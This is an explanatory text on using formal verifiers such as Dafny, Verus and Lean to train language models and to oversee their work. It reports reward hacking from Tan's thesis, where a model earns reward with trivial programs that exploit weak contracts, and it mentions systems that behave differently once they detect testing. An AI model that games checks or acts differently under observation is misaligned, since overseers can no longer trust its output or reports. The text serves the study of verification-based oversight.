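A model can draft a specification and the roles stay separate, as long as a person, or tests from another source, determine whether the draft is right and the text is locked before the proof begins. The model can also help with that review by searching for inputs that expose a fault, because anyone can run such an example and judge the result without reading the formula behind it. Someone who would overlook a missing postcondition in the ladder program can see that a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 needs more than 0 extra rungs.

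## Can the verifier's verdict train and oversee models?

Once someone has locked a specification, Dafny can check any number of answers against it without human review, so researchers use its verdict to train models as well as to select finished proofs. The model attempts a task several times, the verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is attractive for Dafny and Verus because little verified code exists for models to learn from.

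### Turning a verdict into an update

The simplest method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the attempts that verify and trains the model to reproduce them. It throws the failed attempts away.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, explains a popular version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes K attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if it verifies and 0 if it does not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

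Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the K rewards, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

Suppose that a model makes four attempts and only the first verifies. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

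```
reward         1       0       0       0
advantage   +1.73   -0.58   -0.58   -0.58
```

The single success gets a large advantage because it was rare. If three of the four attempts had verified, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.58.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all four succeed. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

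1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

When the reward is the verifier's pass/fail verdict, GRPO learns from a task only if the model's attempts include both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this in eight attempts is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1, and 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. GRPO therefore learns mostly from tasks that the model solves some of the time.

GRPO also penalises a correct program if the solver fails to prove it. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses rejection fine-tuning for this reason. Suppose the second attempt in the example above was also correct, but Z3 ran out of time on it. An accurate verdict would have given it an advantage of +1, but it gets −0.58. With rejection fine-tuning, the model would only have missed one good example. Some of this penalty is useful, since the model has to learn to write programs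 that Z3 can prove. It does harm when the timeout depends on something irrelevant, such as a variable's name.

### Making training data

An early system, dafny-annotator, used Dafny to help create its training data. It adds annotations to programs like this one, which finds a whole-number square root:

```
method Root(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s * s <= n
  ensures n < (s + 1) * (s + 1)
{
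  s := 0;
  while n >= (s + 1) * (s + 1) {
    s := s + 1;
  }
}
```

For n = 10, the method returns 3. Dafny can't verify the loop without the invariant `s * s <= n`, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* explains with a similar program.

The model proposes five annotations without giving their locations. The tool tries each one wherever the syntax allows and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. It repeats this until the method verifies, for at most five rounds. Unlike Laurel, it can keep an annotation that doesn't complete the proof, so a true but useless one such as `s >= 0` can use up a round.

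In *dafny-annotator*, Poesia, Loughridge and Amin (2024) trained two small models to propose better annotations. They removed the last annotation from an annotated program and trained the models to predict it. They repeated this until no annotations were left, so a program with three annotations gave three training examples.

They also spent $10 on having GPT-4o write a synthetic dataset, DafnySynth. GPT-4o generated ideas for programs, implemented them, and then annotated the programs and extended them with small changes. Dafny checked the results. It fully verified only 46 of the 699 programs, but the others were still useful because Dafny had proved the annotations they contained. The whole set yielded 923 distinct examples.

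The test used 83 programs that Dafny could not verify without annotations:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 programs from GitHub | 15.7% | 39.8% |
| DafnySynth | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Both | 50.6% | 39.8% |

With both datasets, Llama went from 13 verified programs to 42. For CodeLlama, adding the synthetic data brought no improvement over the GitHub programs alone. The evidence for synthetic data is therefore mixed, and both models are now very old.

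*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) generates whole verified programs. It starts with about 12,800 programming-contest problems that come with Python solutions and tests. A language model first writes a Dafny contract for each problem. The system then freezes the contract, so that when the model writes the program and proof, it may add postconditions but not remove any.

The contracts were often too weak, and repeated rounds of error correction weakened them further. ATLAS therefore turns the tests into small lemmas. For a sorting contract, a test might have the input [3, 5, 3] and the output [3, 3, 5]. Dafny first checks that this output satisfies the contract. The system then substitutes a wrong output, such as [3, 5, 5]. If Dafny can prove that the wrong output satisfies the contract too, the contract is too weak. If the proof fails, the contract is probably strong enough to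 rule out that output, though Dafny may have missed a valid proof.

The process produced 2,751 verified programs. The researchers broke its records into 19,385 training examples for tasks such as writing a contract from an English description or restoring a deleted invariant. More than a third are repairs, which use the failed attempts.

They then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on these examples. With ten attempts per program, its score on DafnyBench rose from 32.4% to 56.9%. The trained model reached 55.8% on its first attempt, so the other nine added only 1.1 points. According to Bakšys and colleagues, 26.9% of the benchmark verifies without any annotations. If both versions of the model solved all of those programs, the score on the rest rose from about 8% to 41%, a larger improvement than on the full benchmark.

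On DafnySynthesis, where the model writes the contract, program and proof from an English description, the score rose from 15.8% to 65.8% with five attempts. It reached 58.4% without the contract checks in the training data. The benchmark accepts any verified program with a non-trivial contract, so these scores do not show how often the contract matched the description.

### Self-play

DafnySynth came from a stronger model than the ones it trained, as did the data for DafnyPro's small models. Wilf and colleagues tested whether a model with only 3 billion parameters could improve by training on its own solutions. Their system works in Verus and repeats four steps:

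1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification in a collection.
2. Verus checks the attempts, and the system keeps at most one verified solution per specification.
3. The system trains a fresh copy of the original model on these solutions, and this copy becomes the next solver.
4. A proposer writes new specifications. Its prompt contains earlier ones, labelled as easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded.

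The labels are meant to produce tasks of useful difficulty, but the proposer followed them only loosely. The solver succeeded in 55% of its attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

The collection began with 274 specifications translated from Dafny, and no human-written solutions went into the training. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded:

| Method | Starting specifications | MBPP | HumanEval |
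|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training without new specifications | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems that the system did not train on in these tests. The last row is the best evidence that the verdict helps training. When the system trained on every solution, right or wrong, self-play did no better overall than training without new specifications.

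Frequent updates also helped. The success rate on the starting collection was 21.0% with 1,000 new specifications in a single round and 42.3% with the same number spread over five rounds.

The paper's summary reports a larger improvement, of up to 9.6 times. This figure comes from a separate test in which the system trained on MBPP's own specifications and scored 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for training without new specifications. That baseline did worse than prompting with no training, so the ratio overstates the benefit of self-play.

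Unless Verus has a bug, a model can't be rewarded for a solution that violates its specification, but it can still exploit the specification. Wilf and colleagues' description of formal verification as a "non-exploitable training signal" is therefore right only about solutions.

### Rewarding the wrong program

Tan trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 618 programming problems from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. The model made eight attempts at each problem. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. It received 0 if it failed to compile, changed the contract or used a bypass construct covered by the checks.

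On 265 problems held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The thesis gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they are not pass rates, because programs that compiled but failed to verify also earned some reward. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified.

Tan then examined the model's answers to five of the held-out problems. In one, about packing cowbells into boxes, the only postcondition was that the result is not negative. The model's entire program was:

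```
result := 0;
```

Another problem was to compute the area of a farm that remains after roads are built. Its contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function that the file defined as ab − a − b + 1. The model just called that function. The contract allows only one answer, so it is not weak, but it also supplies that answer. Marking the function as ghost code would have prevented the call, although the model could still have copied the formula.

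Training makes a weak specification more harmful, because the reward changes how the model behaves on later tasks. Suppose three of four attempts at the cowbell problem are serious but fail to verify, and the fourth returns 0 and verifies. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the serious attempts get −0.58 each, so training makes serious attempts rarer. In the answers Tan examined, the programs quickly became shorter and more alike. Five problems are too few to show how much of the total reward came from such shortcuts.

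Tan responded by filtering the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, how well the contract matched the description and how much of the solution it gave away, and filtering left 1,149. When Tan repeated the training on these, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. After filtering, the reward was a more reliable measure of success but less frequent, since more groups of attempts probably failed completely.

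A further experiment let a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters revise its program up to three times in response to Dafny's errors. The reward for a verified program was 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and about 0.56 and 0.42 on the third and fourth, to encourage early success. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

The rise from 5.4% to this 31.1% is a fairer measure of what the training achieved than the thesis's comparison with 9.7% for the earlier run. The earlier model was smaller and had one attempt, and the 9.7% is an average reward.

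The model mostly learned to write better first attempts. In a sample of 320 held-out runs, it succeeded on the first attempt in 87 and repaired only three of the 233 initial failures. In more than half of the training runs that began with a failure, the model later made empty or nearly empty changes. Tan suggests training future models on pairs of failed and repaired proofs, much like the repairs in ATLAS.

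### Recursive search in Lean

The second half of Tan's thesis uses the verifier's verdict to guide a search, with no further training, and it uses Lean instead of Dafny. The system first tries a direct proof. If that fails, a model writes a proof sketch made of unproved `have` statements, Lean's version of a cut. The system tries to prove each statement separately and breaks down the difficult ones in the same way. It then combines the proofs, and Lean checks the result.

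On 26 verified-programming tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 12 with a plain repair loop and 18 with the most successful version of this search. The search called the model about 20 times as often and cost $133 instead of $19. Tan did not give the plain loop the same budget, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

On 30 harder tasks from a verified cryptographic library, the search solved two, while a plain repair loop solved three, or five when the model could use Lean's search and diagnostic tools. According to Tan, the search often used its budget on intermediate statements that did not help complete the proof.

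### A weak checker for a strong model

The same verdict could help people oversee a model whose work they can't fully follow. Someone who reviews a stronger model's code has to understand it, and may miss a flaw or believe a persuasive but wrong explanation. If the code comes with a proof, the reviewer only has to understand the specification.

The argument depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and points out that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. Soundness does not depend on who wrote the proof, so even a simple checker can supervise a much stronger model, as long as someone can state the desired property formally.

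This describes a checker for explicit proofs better than it describes Dafny, which relies on all of Z3 unless the solver also produces certificates.

If the same verdict is used for both training and oversight, the trained model may be especially good at finding gaps in the check, because training rewards anything that passes it. Tan's checks caught altered contracts and `assume false`, but the program that returned 0 passed them all. An overseer therefore needs evidence that was not used in the reward, such as a person's review of the specification or hidden tests.

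### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of oversight from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
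- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In program verification, the meaning of the programming language largely takes the place of the world model. The `Root` method can affect only its own variables, so its contract doesn't have to describe people or physics. By contrast, a proof that a household robot won't hurt anyone has to describe the home and the people in it.

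The case for this approach starts with the limits of testing. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. A proof, by contrast, covers every situation that the world model includes.

The proposal does not require a perfect world model. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet its specification with probability at least

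(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so even a small error rate leaves a long-running system with a weak guarantee.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the expert work of proving. That has largely happened for mathematics and for many programs. They also hoped to keep the proving system safe by training it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the rest of the world. But the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean were instances of Claude, a general-purpose model, so they lacked this protection.

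They acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful, for example, depends on countless facts about the person and the situation. A simpler measure may match people's judgement in ordinary cases and fail once a system optimises for it. The cowbell contract failed in this way, even though it was only meant to describe a short program.

Max Tegmark, one of the 17 authors, also co-wrote DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark and supervised Tan's thesis. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, describes a toy example in which an automated tool extracts the algorithm that a neural network has learned for adding numbers and writes it as a Python program. The researchers then prove in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The proof covers only the extracted program, so to benefit from it, one would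 have to run that program in place of the network or prove that the two always agree.

### Can anyone specify harm?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal proofs will not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. The main objection is that a proof applies to a system of symbols, while the harms people worry about are physical and social.

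Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for every permitted input, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

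Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA-making machines with a proven limit on the risk of harmful uses. To predict from first principles what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body, perhaps for years. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, similarly points out that biologists know little about what much human RNA does. The speaker welcomes AI tools for writing verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

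Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. I don't find this convincing, because a planner's model only has to be good enough for one plan to work, while a verifier's model has to cover every way the system could cause harm. People also have to be able to inspect the verifier's model, whereas the planner's could be implicit in a neural network.

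Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. The model can include its own uncertainty, which carries through to the final bound.

The two sides are closer than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Dickson does not object to using formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that harm is impossible or a bound on its probability. They still disagree about whether anyone can make such a bound reliable against a determined attacker or a very capable AI system.

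Much also depends on which property someone wants to prove:

| Property | What the specification needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's authorization engine makes the decisions its specification requires | Rules for allowing a request | Proved and in use |
| A DNA machine's software refuses every sequence on a list | The list and a rule for matching | Proposed, but a property of a program |
| A DNA machine never makes anything harmful | A model of human biology and a definition of harm | Proposed, with no adequate model |
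| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | A model of people and society, and a definition of harm | Proposed, with no adequate model |

The second row is close to one of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues call low-hanging fruit. Their other examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips with a remote off switch. Each replaces a question about harm with one about what a machine will do. People still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and a proof about the software would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from it.
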